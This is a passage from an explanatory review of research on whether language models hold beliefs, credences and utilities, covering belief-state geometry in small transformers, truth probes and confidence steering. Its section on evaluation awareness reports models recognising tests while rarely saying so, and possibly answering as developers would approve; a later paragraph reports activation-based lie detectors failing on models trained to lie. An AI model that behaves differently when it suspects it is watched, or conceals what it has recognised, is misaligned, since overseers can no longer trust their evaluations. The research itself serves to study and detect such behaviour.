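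The calculation assumes that the model believes the promise. An essay competition whose sponsor saves a thousand people from terminal illness is not very plausible, and a model that considers it fictional has no reason to try harder. Zhou and Ackerman point out that harmful outcomes in the same kind of prompt did lower the quality of the work, so the models were not ignoring the promises. This reply is only partly convincing, because developers train models to avoid helping with harmful projects, and mentioning a bioweapon could trigger that training even if the model thinks the story is invented. Responding to a request for effort also doesn't require the model to believe anything about a sponsor. The experiment therefore shows that the fitted utilities did not work as incentives in these prompts, but not whether they would if the model were convinced that the stakes were real.

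The utilities may still predict other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Katarina Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Advising someone where to donate is much like saying which outcome is better, so a model could give that advice from the same ranking that produces its forced choices, without the ranking affecting how hard it works.

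### Suspicion of being tested

Recent models can often tell when they are being tested. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a report by the think tank IAPS, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor. A question about kayaks or an essay competition may arouse less suspicion than those evaluations, but both are unlike most user requests.

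A model's suspicion that it is being tested could affect the two kinds of experiment in opposite ways. In forced choices, the model may give the answers it expects its developers to approve of. If it has a consistent idea of what they approve of, its choices will fit a utility function well, but the function will describe that idea. In the incentive experiment, the model has less reason to believe the sponsor is real, so even a real preference might not improve its writing. Suspicion could therefore produce the combination that Zhou and Ackerman found, coherent choices and ineffective incentives in the same model. However, they did not test the latest frontier models, which may recognise tests more often.

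Reading a model's reasoning is not a reliable way to check whether it has recognised a test. According to the think tank IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. If both figures applied to the same conversations, and every conversation in which the model mentioned a test were removed, it would still have recognised the test in about 80 per cent of the rest.

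## Small networks trained on data with known probabilities

Nobody knows what credence a language model should have about a film's review score, so researchers have no correct value to look for in its activations. But if they write the program that generates the training sequences, they can use Bayes' rule to calculate the exact probabilities an ideal observer would hold after each token. They can then train a small network on the sequences and check whether its activations encode those probabilities.

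### Beliefs about a hidden cause

Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it repeatedly. One coin is fair and the other lands heads 90 per cent of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies the credence in each coin by the probability that coin gave to the observed toss, then rescales the results to sum to 1. After one head, the credence in the biased coin is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.64.$$

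A second head raises the credence in the coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time to 0.76. The forecast probability of heads on the next toss is then 81 per cent, which is the average of 90 and 50 per cent weighted by the credences in the two coins.

In a hidden Markov model, the hidden cause can also change. At each step the process moves at random between hidden states, with probabilities that depend only on its current state, and it emits a visible token. Suppose the person tossing the coin secretly swaps it for the other one after 10 per cent of tosses. An observer who has seen one head should then lower the credence in the biased coin from 0.64 to 0.61 before the next toss, and a second head raises it to only 0.74. In general, if the row vector $\eta$ lists the observer's credences in the hidden states, and entry $(i,j)$ of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of moving from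 state $i$ to state $j$ while emitting token $x$, the updated credences are

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability the observer gave to the token.

These lists of credences are called belief states. With two hidden states, each belief state is a point on a line between certainty in one state and certainty in the other. With three, it is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty in one state. Such shapes, in any number of dimensions, are called simplexes. The belief states after every possible sequence form a set of points in the simplex, called the belief-state geometry of the process.

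### A fractal in the residual stream

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for this geometry in a transformer with four layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers. They trained it to predict the next token of a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the token that matches its state with probability 0.85. An observer who starts with no information and sees AB should have credences of 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05 in the three states. After BA the first two numbers swap. Each token maps the triangle of possible credences into a smaller part of itself, so applying the three maps repeatedly produces a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies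 of itself.

After training, Shai and colleagues recorded the activations $a$ for all possible inputs and used linear regression to find the matrix $W$ and vector $c$ for which $Wa + c$ came closest to the ideal belief state. The resulting points reproduced the fractal in detail, although the network was trained only on tokens, not hidden states.

Several controls count against the possibility that the regression produced the fractal by accident, which was a risk because it had 64 numbers to work with. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and a map fitted to 20 per cent of the inputs worked on the other 80 per cent. With the belief states shuffled among the inputs, the regression placed every input near the centre of the triangle.

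Good prediction alone could still explain the result. In Mess3, if $b_A$ is the credence in the state that matches token A, the probability that the next token is A is

$$0.114 + 0.659\,b_A,$$

and the same formula holds for B and C. The next-token probabilities therefore determine the belief state, and any network with accurate outputs must contain it in some form.

### Different beliefs behind the same prediction

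In other processes, different belief states can give the same next-token prediction. One simple example repeats a cycle of 0, then 1, then a random bit. An observer whose first two tokens are 01 knows that the random bit comes next. After 10, the observer can't tell which of the two tokens was the random one, so the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The forecast is 50 per cent in both contexts, but the belief states differ in what they predict after that. If the next token is 0, the one after it is certain to be 0 in the first context and 1 in the second.

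Shai and colleagues tested a harder process of this type, in which two random bits precede a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which share the same next-token probabilities. The distances between the belief states recovered from the network closely matched the distances between the ideal ones ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched the distances between next-token predictions much less well ($R^2 = 0.31$). The activations therefore distinguish contexts for which the network makes the same next-token predictions, which they could not do if they encoded only those predictions. Pre-training encourages these distinctions because they help the network predict later tokens.

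No single layer contained this geometry, and the researchers recovered it only by combining the activations of all four layers. A transformer built by hand solves the task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Good prediction therefore doesn't require a linear representation, and the finding that training produces one is empirical.

But activations also carry information about recent tokens, and a regression may do part of the Bayesian calculation itself. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained two-layer transformers on processes with four hidden states, then fitted the same kind of map to untrained transformers and to a list of the last four tokens. Belief states were about as easy to recover from the untrained networks as from the trained ones, and the list worked as well or better. The trained networks' loss was still slightly above the ideal, so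 longer training might have given them an advantage. In the experiments by Shai and colleagues, the regression's error fell as training went on, but a good linear fit is still weak evidence of a learned belief state unless an untrained network does clearly worse.

### Recurrent networks that match Bayes-optimal agents

A recurrent network reads one input at a time and has a fixed-size memory, so it needs a summary such as a belief state more than a transformer does, which can look back at every earlier token. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, trained LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, on ten families of prediction tasks and four of choice tasks. Each episode lasted 20 steps and had new hidden parameters, such as the bias of a coin, which the network had to infer as it went. In the choice tasks, it repeatedly picked one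 of two slot machines with unknown payoffs. The best strategy balances playing the machine that has paid more so far against learning about the other.

The trained networks made almost the same predictions as Bayes-optimal agents and earned almost the same rewards from the slot machines. To compare their internal states, Mikulik and colleagues trained another network to translate one agent's memory into the other's, then checked whether the translated memory produced the same outputs. Translating from the trained network to the Bayes-optimal agent worked very well, but the reverse was less reliable. They suspect that the trained network stores details that a Bayes-optimal agent can discard. For instance, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads both contain two heads and one tail, but they might leave the network in different states.

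Mikulik and colleagues could often translate the memories of untrained networks about as accurately as those of trained ones, probably because a random recurrent network tends to put each history in a different state. The strongest evidence is therefore that the translated states also produce the right outputs. The slot-machine tasks involve rewards as well as probabilities, but the researchers chose the rewards and did not look for a separate variable that stored them.

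### How attention carries out the update

Bayes' rule updates one token at a time and multiplies probabilities. Attention takes a weighted sum over all the earlier tokens at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied how one-layer transformers trained on versions of Mess3 bridge this gap. They found that the activations after attention, but before the feed-forward layer, approximately encode

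$$P(S) + \sum_s \big[P(S \mid z_s) - P(S)\big],$$

where $S$ is the current hidden state and $z_s$ is the token at position $s$. This starts from the credences an observer would have without any evidence and adds the change that each token would cause if it were the only one seen. Older tokens count for less. In a version where the process stays in its state 70 per cent of the time, a token's effect shrinks to 55 per cent of its previous size with each step, and the attention weights fall at the same rate.

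The sum departs from Bayes' rule because it overweights repeated evidence. If each state emits its own token 60 per cent of the time, the credence in the matching state should be 0.79 after three As in a row, but the sum gives 0.83. As the run lengthens, the correct value approaches 0.82 and the sum approaches 0.93. The feed-forward layer then brings this distorted pattern close to the correct geometry.

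The account also predicts when a transformer with one attention head will fail. If the process is more likely to move to any given other state than to stay where it is, a token's effect on the belief alternates between positive and negative. A single head can't produce this pattern because attention weights are never negative. Transformers with one head learned an incomplete geometry on such processes, and adding a second head corrected it. This confirmed prediction is better evidence about the mechanism than a resemblance between two fractals, but it covers only very small networks and one family of processes.

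A network trained on a single process might learn shortcuts that work only there. To rule this out, *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) used a new process with five hidden states for each sequence and put the process's probabilities at the start of the input. It compared the uncertainty in a transformer's predictions with the exact Bayesian value. At the training length of 20 steps, the average difference was 0.000075 bits. It grew to 0.029 bits at 50 steps, which is still small and suggests that the network had learned an approximate updating procedure. Switching off attention in the top two layers had little effect on the error at 20 steps but raised it to 1.79 bits at 50 steps.

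The type of architecture matters less than whether it can update a belief as the hidden cause changes. In a comparison on the same task, the error was 0.049 bits for a transformer and 0.024 for Mamba, an architecture without attention, but 0.41 for an LSTM. An LSTM did well when the hidden cause stayed fixed, as in the tasks Mikulik and colleagues used. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) compared transformers with ideal Bayesian predictors on six kinds of data. Two-layer transformers came close to the ideal when the structure of the data was visible in the tokens. When the structure was hidden, adding layers and training for longer closed most of the gap.

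### Separate beliefs and alternative hidden states

Networks may also simplify the belief state by splitting it into separate beliefs. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined five processes, each with a three-dimensional hidden state, into a single stream of tokens. A joint belief about all five needs $3^5 - 1 = 242$ numbers, whereas five separate beliefs need two each, or ten in total. When the processes were independent, separate beliefs lost no information, and nearly all the variation in the trained network's activations fell within 11 dimensions.

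The researchers then replaced some of the tokens at random. Separate beliefs about the five processes are then no longer enough for optimal prediction, because a token that might be noise is uncertain evidence about all five together. Early in training, the networks still used about ten dimensions, which made their predictions less accurate. They added more dimensions only later, and only if the noise was strong. So for part of their training, they treated some beliefs as independent when an ideal observer would have linked them.

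The belief states also depend on how the experimenter describes the process. Infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences, so a credence of 0.6 in "state A" has meaning only relative to one of them. Shai and colleagues argue in the 2024 paper that the smallest model is a natural choice. But *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) found that transformers and recurrent networks sometimes use more compact descriptions, based on the mathematics of quantum theory and its generalisations, instead of probabilities over ordinary hidden states. Such a network can hold all the information required to forecast the sequence without storing a credence in each state the experimenter named.

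### Whether the network uses the geometry

Shai and colleagues recovered belief states from their transformer but did not test whether it used them. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested this on the same network in *Pretty Linear Liars*. They moved its activations along the directions found by regression, as if shifting the belief from one point in the triangle to another, and checked whether the output probabilities changed as Bayes' rule requires. The output probabilities barely changed, even though the same directions recovered the fractal almost perfectly.

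The explanation lies in how regression assigns weights. Along each independent direction of variation in the activations, the weight is

$$w = \frac{\text{covariance with the belief}}{\text{variance} + \lambda/n},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is a penalty on large weights. Ordinary regression sets $\lambda$ to zero. A direction in which the activations hardly vary can then receive an enormous weight because of a tiny correlation with the belief. In this network, a single direction with almost no variance held more than 90 per cent of the squared weight.

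Emneby and colleagues fitted regressions with different penalties and kept the one whose directions had the most accurate effect on the outputs. It recovered beliefs less accurately than the original regression (an average squared error of 0.004 instead of 0.0001), but the error in the altered outputs fell from 0.214 to 0.002. The outputs now moved mostly as Bayes' rule predicts. So the network does use a representation of the belief state, but it differs from the one the original regression found.

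This intervention took place just before the final output step. Since the belief state determines the next-token probabilities in Mess3, the result shows that the output step uses this representation, but not that the network uses one belief state to compute the next. A stricter test would use a process like the one with two random bits, where changing the belief state can leave the next prediction unchanged but should alter later ones.

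The effect of such interventions also depends on how clearly the tokens indicate the hidden state. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, replacing a network's activations with the average for a chosen hidden state moved its output towards that state's true token probabilities. The divergence between the output and those probabilities fell from 0.785 to 0.323 when the tokens gave clear evidence of the hidden state, but the effect was not specific to the chosen state when the evidence was weak.

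### From artificial sequences to natural text

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) extended the method to language models in *The Shape of Beliefs* by prompting Llama 3.2 with long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about a hundred numbers, the model's forecasts matched the bell curve, and its activations lay on curved surfaces corresponding to the bell curve's mean and spread. When the mean jumped from 300 to 700, the forecast's mean adjusted quickly, but its spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. Moving the activations in a straight line between those for two different means distorted the forecast, while moving them along the curved surface largely preserved its shape.

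These surfaces describe the forecast for the next number, not a credence about the mean. After seeing a thousand numbers with a standard deviation of 100, an ideal observer would know the mean to within about 3 but should still forecast the next number with a spread of 100. The experiment shows that the model represents the spread of its forecast, but not whether it separately represents its uncertainty about the mean.

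Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, put a known hidden process into ordinary prose. Jerpelea steered a language model while it wrote 400,000 short documents, using one of eight vectors, arranged in a ring, at every token. The active vector changed occasionally, always to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on the text alone. A linear map from its activations explained about half the variation in an ideal observer's belief state ($R^2 = 0.49$). The map identified the active vector 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the ideal observer.

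Much of this came from recognising the style of the current text. A control network trained on documents in which the vector could jump to any of the other seven had no ring to learn, but its activations still reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 on the original documents. Only the remaining 0.08 seems to come from learning how the hidden state moves. The two networks did equally well on text before the first change of vector, where learning this does not help, which supports this interpretation. Jerpelea did not test whether changing the recovered beliefs would change the network's predictions.

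Some evidence comes from interventions on a language model trained to imitate Bayesian updating. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), inserting activations typical of a strong belief about one of four features changed the model's recommendation to the one that belief implied. A random vector of the same size had almost no effect. However, the intervention had to be large, and training on Bayesian answers may have created a representation that ordinary training would not.

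Ordinary text has no known generating process, so nobody can calculate the ideal belief state and compare a network with it. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched the activations of Gemma 2 9B for groups of features that formed a simplex, and found 13 candidates. In five of them, a point's position in the simplex predicted the model's next token better than any single feature did, as we would expect if the position encoded a mixture of possibilities. One of the five, which seemed to distinguish first-, second- and third-person text, also had the highest score (0.42) when Levinson used the candidates to steer the model's writing. But groups of features chosen at random scored up to 0.36, and position in this candidate's simplex was the better predictor only near the corners, where a belief state would be close to certainty.

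## Probing language models for degrees of belief

Researchers looking for beliefs inside language models usually start with statements they already know to be true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France", because nobody can calculate the belief state an ideal observer would have after reading ordinary text. They then train a probe to separate the true statements from the false ones using the model's activations. These probes are often accurate, but it is much less clear whether they measure what the model believes or how strongly it believes it.

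### How a linear probe works

A researcher collects a few thousand statements, labels each one true or false, and runs them through the model. For each statement, the researcher records the activations $h$ at one layer, usually at the last token, since earlier positions have not received information from the whole statement. The probe computes a score and converts it into a number between 0 and 1:

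$$s = w \cdot h + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

Training adjusts the probe's weights $w$ and constant $b$ to reduce the logarithmic loss on the labels, and does not change the language model. The points where $s = 0$ form a flat boundary in the space of activations, and the probe classifies statements on one side of it as true. The vector $w$ is perpendicular to this boundary, and researchers often call it a truth direction. Finally, researchers test the probe on statements that were not used in training.

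*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier by Lennart Bürger and colleagues that used activations from layer 12 of Llama 3 8B, after some extra processing, to distinguish true statements from false ones with 94 per cent accuracy. The middle layers predicted truth best, so the information is available well before the model produces an answer.

### What a probe's accuracy can hide

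A probe may learn the task on its own instead of detecting information the network already represents. To check for this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019. For example, a researcher could give every city a random label and attach it to all statements about that city. The network was not trained on these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising the cities. If the probe does almost as well on the random labels as on truth, its accuracy on truth is weak evidence that the network represents truth. Simple linear probes are less able to memorise, which is one reason to prefer them.

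Similar sentences in the training and test sets can also inflate a probe's accuracy. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) avoids this in an experiment with coherent and incoherent statements. Each item came in five versions, and all five went into the same set. The probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) rose from 0.50 at the model's input to 0.79 at layer 18. Classifiers given only the number of tokens, or only which words and strings of letters occurred, scored between 0.49 and 0.54, so superficial features of the wording do not explain the result.

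A tougher comparison uses a text encoder, a separate model that turns a sentence into a vector representing its meaning. If a probe trained on the encoder's vectors predicts truth as well as the original probe, the original may have learned which kinds of sentence tend to be true, and its success is not evidence of anything specific to the language model. Testing on a topic left out of training guards against a narrower version of this problem, in which the probe learns facts about particular topics, such as cities or animals.

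Even a probe that works on new topics may detect a correlate of truth, such as being easy to verify online, instead of truth itself. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) compare such a probe to an image classifier that is trained on cows in grass and camels on sand and may therefore label a cow on sand as a camel. Researchers could address this by including sentences for which the correlate differs from truth, but many of these sentences are disputed claims that researchers cannot label with confidence.

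Finally, a probe can decode information that the network never uses. *Pretty Linear Liars* showed this for belief states in a small transformer, and *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) found a related case in a pre-trained language model reading sequences from a hidden Markov model. A linear probe could recover the ideal observer's credences from the first few layers. But replacing the activations there, or even the whole residual stream at that point, with those from a different sequence did not change the output as it would have if the model relied on them. The model evidently got the information it needed in some other way.

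Interventions on the probe's direction $d$, scaled to length 1, come in two forms:

$$h' = h + \alpha d \quad\text{(steering)}, \qquad h' = h - (d\cdot h)\,d \quad\text{(removal)}.$$

*A necessity check for linear safety probes* argues that researchers usually stop after steering, which shows only that a large enough push along the probe's direction can change behaviour. Removing that direction tests whether the behaviour depends on it. A large push may disrupt the network in ways unrelated to belief, so researchers should compare its effect with that of random vectors of the same size. Removing a direction the network uses may still have no effect if the network holds the same information elsewhere.

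### Truth, correctness and strength of belief

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.3 in rain tomorrow, and tomorrow turns out dry. A perfect probe for truth would give "it will rain tomorrow" a value of 0, because the statement is false. If the model has to forecast yes or no, it should answer no, and if it is well calibrated, that answer will be right on 70 per cent of the days for which it has this credence. A probe for the correctness of the model's answer should therefore output 0.7, while a probe for its belief in rain should output 0.3.

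Researchers can label statements as true or false by checking them against the world, and can label a model's answers as correct or incorrect by having it answer questions and checking the results. For example, *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) trains linear probes to predict either whether the model's answer was right or how often it was right in 50 attempts at the same question. No comparable label exists for strength of belief, so studies of "belief" often use a probe for truth or correctness instead.

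A probe trained to predict whether a model's answers are correct can fail to measure the model's confidence, because it may only recognise hard questions. If a model makes more mistakes on long problems, a probe that detects length will predict those mistakes, even if the model is equally confident about problems of every length. *Confidence is Not Competence* (2025), which looks for a model's belief about whether a problem is solvable, controls the length of the problems for this reason. Length is easy to control, but other correlates of difficulty may be harder. For example, a model might do badly on questions about obscure composers while being sure of its answers, and a probe that learned this pattern would predict the model's mistakes better than the model's own confidence does.

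### Why a truth probe's output is not a credence

A truth probe's output, a number between 0 and 1, can't be read directly as the model's credence, because it depends partly on how the researcher trained the probe. For example, a statement with a score of 1 gets an output of 0.73. Doubling the probe's weights and constant doubles the score and raises the output to 0.88, but doesn't change how the probe classifies any statement. If the probe separates the true and false training statements perfectly, scaling up the weights and constant always lowers the loss, so how close the outputs get to 0 and 1 depends on how strongly the researcher penalizes large weights and when they stop training.

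Recalibrating the probe on new statements would correct its scale, so that 88 per cent of statements scored 0.88 would be true. That is still a fact about statements and labels, and the model's own confidence could differ from it. For example, a model might be 90 per cent confident of both well-known facts and popular myths, while its activations also encode whether a sentence sounds like folklore. The probe can learn that folklore is usually false and give the myths 0.2. This score would be a good forecast of whether the myths are true, but it would greatly understate the model's confidence in them.

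Levinstein and Herrmann make the same point with an investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The investor can forecast perfectly by reversing the uncle's advice. The forecasts depend entirely on what the uncle says, but the uncle does not believe them or use them when he buys shares.

Distance from the boundary also doesn't distinguish being undecided from knowing nothing about a subject. A probe with two classes puts a sentence about an invented village on one side or the other, and its training doesn't ensure that such sentences land near the boundary. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, respond to faulty assumptions in earlier probes by using more than two classes. They combine this with conformal prediction, which uses extra labelled examples to control how often a classifier's set of possible answers leaves out the right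 one. This makes the classification more cautious, but the labels still come from the researcher.

### Replacing labels with the laws of probability

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the idea that few features of a sentence behave like truth under negation. It writes each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" ($x^+$) and once with "No" ($x^-$), and records the model's activations for both. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activations from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activations from every "No" version, so that the probe cannot succeed just by detecting the last word. Finally, it trains a probe $p$ to minimise the average over all questions of

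$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. A probe could make this term zero by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term requires one of the two probabilities to be small.

The second term also prevents the probe from measuring credences. If a model has a credence of 0.3 in rain, the coherent outputs of 0.3 for rain and 0.7 for no rain have a loss of 0.09. Outputs of 0.01 and 0.99 have a loss of 0.0001, so training pushes the outputs towards 0 and 1 whatever the model's credence. As Levinstein and Herrmann note, this loss is not a proper scoring rule. At best, the probe could identify which statements a model accepts.

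Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions. One model had trained on most of the questions. Across the other five, contrast-consistent search was right 71.2 per cent of the time on average, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards particular answers. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7 per cent. The comparison slightly favours contrast-consistent search, because it sorts answers into two groups without identifying which group is true, and the researchers chose whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

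They also put a series of wrong answers before each question, to encourage the models to continue making mistakes. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. The probe's accuracy on the same model did not fall (82.1 per cent before, 83.8 after), which suggests that the activations can preserve the right answer when the output is wrong.

A more recent paper, *Did you lie*, tested four lie detectors on models prompted to lie and on 13 models trained to lie. Detectors worked better on more capable models when the lying was prompted, but every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on the models trained to lie. A probe that still finds the truth after a misleading prompt may therefore fail when training has changed how the model handles the truth.

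The more basic difficulty is that many properties obey the law for negations. For any property $P$ of a sentence $x$,

$$\Pr(x \text{ and } P) + \Pr(\text{not } x \text{, or not } P) = 1.$$

A probe that detected whether a sentence was both true and widely believed could therefore satisfy the first term of the loss perfectly. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) found settings in which contrast-consistent search and similar methods detected a prominent feature other than knowledge. They expect future methods without labels to have trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains part of the problem. Subtracting the averages removes the difference between "Yes" and "No", which is the most prominent difference between the two versions, but the next most prominent difference need not be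 truth.

### The failures on negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann tested both kinds of probe on LLaMA 30B, which has 60 layers. For the version with labels, they followed a design by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, whose probes were small neural networks with three hidden layers. They trained the probes on several topics, then tested them first on another topic and then on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the percentage of scientific statements that the probes classified correctly.

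| Layer | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after training that included some negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |
| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |

For the last column, they also trained the probes on the original scientific statements and on 550 negated statements about companies. Results for the companies were similar but less extreme.

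A probe that had learned nothing about negated statements would be right about 50 per cent of the time. A probe that ignored the word "not" would give each negation the same label as the original sentence, so it would be right only where it had been wrong about the original, which is about 19 per cent of the time at layer 52. The actual score of 37 per cent is between the two, so the probes may have partly learned to detect whether a sentence's subject and predicate belong together, which matches truth only when the sentence contains no negation.

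Bürger and colleagues (2024) offer a possible explanation for why probes can fail on negated statements. They found that a representation of truth can work for both affirmative and negated statements, but that it takes up more than one dimension. Suppose one direction in the activations is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, while a second has the same values for affirmative statements and the opposite values for negated ones. If the training set contains no negations, the two directions always agree on it, so a probe might give the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 2. The probe would score true affirmative statements at $1 + 2 = 3$ but true negated statements at $1 - 2 = -1$. It would get every negated statement wrong, even though the first direction alone would classify them all correctly.

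On this account, the remedy is to train probes on similar numbers of affirmative and negated sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann's 550 negations made up only about 3 per cent of the training set, which might be too few. They also took activations from the last nine layers, whereas Bürger and colleagues had most success with the middle ones. So the experiment shows that these probes did not track truth, but it is weaker evidence that LLaMA 30B did not represent truth.

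Contrast-consistent search did worse still. On simple sentences and their negations, its probes achieved a low loss but were right only 50 to 57 per cent of the time, and 50 is the lowest possible score. At the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for affirmative sentences and 0.04 for negated ones. About half of each were true, so the probe had learned to detect negation. Subtracting each group's average activation should have hidden this difference, but the two groups can differ in other ways that a small neural network can exploit.

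Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that neither method can serve as a lie detector, but they leave open whether language models have beliefs. Keeping track of what is true may help a model predict text, just as an investor who cares only about profit still needs beliefs about companies. They consider it mostly an empirical question whether a particular model does so.

### Testing the four standards together

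Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards to language models and reached a more positive conclusion. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the residual stream and on single attention heads. (Each attention layer consists of several heads, which read from earlier tokens separately before the layer combines their results.)

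Large models did well on accuracy, as their activations differed strongly between true and false statements. Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour, which Mendozza and Søgaard count as use. Probes trained on varied data found truth directions that were consistent across subjects, which supports uniformity. Coherence was only moderate. The results were particularly encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard think the results fit minimal functionalism, the view that a state is a belief if it plays a basic version of belief's usual causal role.

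This goes well beyond a single accuracy score, and the result on uniformity answers part of the earlier worry about probes that work on only one kind of sentence. The result on use is harder to assess. Intervening on a direction can reliably change behaviour without changing it in all the ways a change of belief should. For example, the direction might just make the model more inclined to agree. Moderate coherence is also a bigger problem for credences than for all-or-nothing beliefs. If the decoded values for a statement and its negation are 0.9 and 0.3, the model can still count as accepting the statement and rejecting its negation, but no probability distribution fits both values because they add up to more than 1.

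### Steering a model's confidence

Research on confidence avoids some of these difficulties by starting from what the model reports or does instead of from true and false statements. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) has a model rate its confidence in its answers in words, then builds a vector by subtracting the average activations for 25 answers rated "no chance" from the average for 25 rated "almost certain". Adding this vector to the model's activations, or subtracting it, affects the ratings the model then gives. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* also builds vectors that shift stated confidence. By themselves, these results show only that the vectors control what the model reports, because a vector that merely favoured the words "almost certain" would have the same effect.

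A credence should also affect decisions. The most detailed evidence comes from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, which gave Gemma 3 27B questions with four possible answers and a fifth option, to decline. Steering could change the share of questions it declined from 66.5 to 7.0 per cent. The researchers built the steering vector only from questions the model had answered correctly, and balanced the positions of the chosen answers, so the vector was not just a difference between right and wrong answers or a preference for one position.

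The vector may still encode a tendency to decline. The researchers selected high- and low-confidence questions by ranking them on the probability of the best answer minus the probability of declining. The average probability of declining was 0.12 in the high-confidence group and 0.27 in the low-confidence one. Pushing activations from the first group towards the second could therefore make the model decline more often without changing its estimate of how likely its answer is to be right.

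The researchers address this with a statistical analysis that separates a change in confidence from a change in the rule for using it, and they attribute most of the effect to confidence. But they measured confidence by the probabilities of the answers and of declining. Because the model always chose the most probable option, those probabilities determined whether it declined and were bound to explain most of the effect. The problem resembles the one with Ada and Bruno. If a model declines whenever its confidence $c$ is below a threshold $T$, raising $c$ by 0.1 has the same effect on its choices as lowering $T$ by 0.1.

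*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) uses a better design for this purpose. It takes its steering vectors from one phase of the task and applies them at a different position in the text, in a later phase, so the vectors are less likely to encode the decision to decline. It also builds separate vectors for stated confidence and for confidence measured by output probabilities, and removes the direction along which the two vary together. Steering Gemma 4 31B with what remained of the stated-confidence vector still changed how often it declined. So whatever produces the model's stated confidence influences its decisions in a way that its output probabilities do not fully capture.

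This fits the earlier experiments. In all the models analysed, stated confidence helped predict which questions a model would decline, even after controlling for output probabilities, but it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Such a signal guides action, as a credence should, but it may measure how committed the model is to an answer more than how likely the answer is to be right.

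*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) found that steering a model's internal belief about its answer changed whether it retracted a wrong one. But retracting an answer, like declining to give one, is a decision about the model's own answer. These results don't show whether steering would change both a forecast of rain and the advice about umbrellas, which would distinguish a change in credence from a general increase in caution.

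Some kinds of uncertainty may not lie along a single direction. *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them* repeats the bell-curve experiment by Sarfati and colleagues on Llama 3.2 1B, and the activations again follow curves. A linear probe can closely approximate a short stretch of a curve, but a direction that tracks the spread of narrow distributions well may be inaccurate for wide ones.

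## Signals of value and preference inside networks

Researchers can label statements as true or false, but they have no comparable labels for utilities, so they start their search from either rewards of known size or the network's own choices.

### Reward, value and utility

Reward is the number a training procedure uses to score what a network did. Value is the total reward the network can expect from its current situation onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less. If $s$ is the situation and $\gamma$ a discount factor between 0 and 1,

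$$V(s) = E\big[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots \mid s\big].$$

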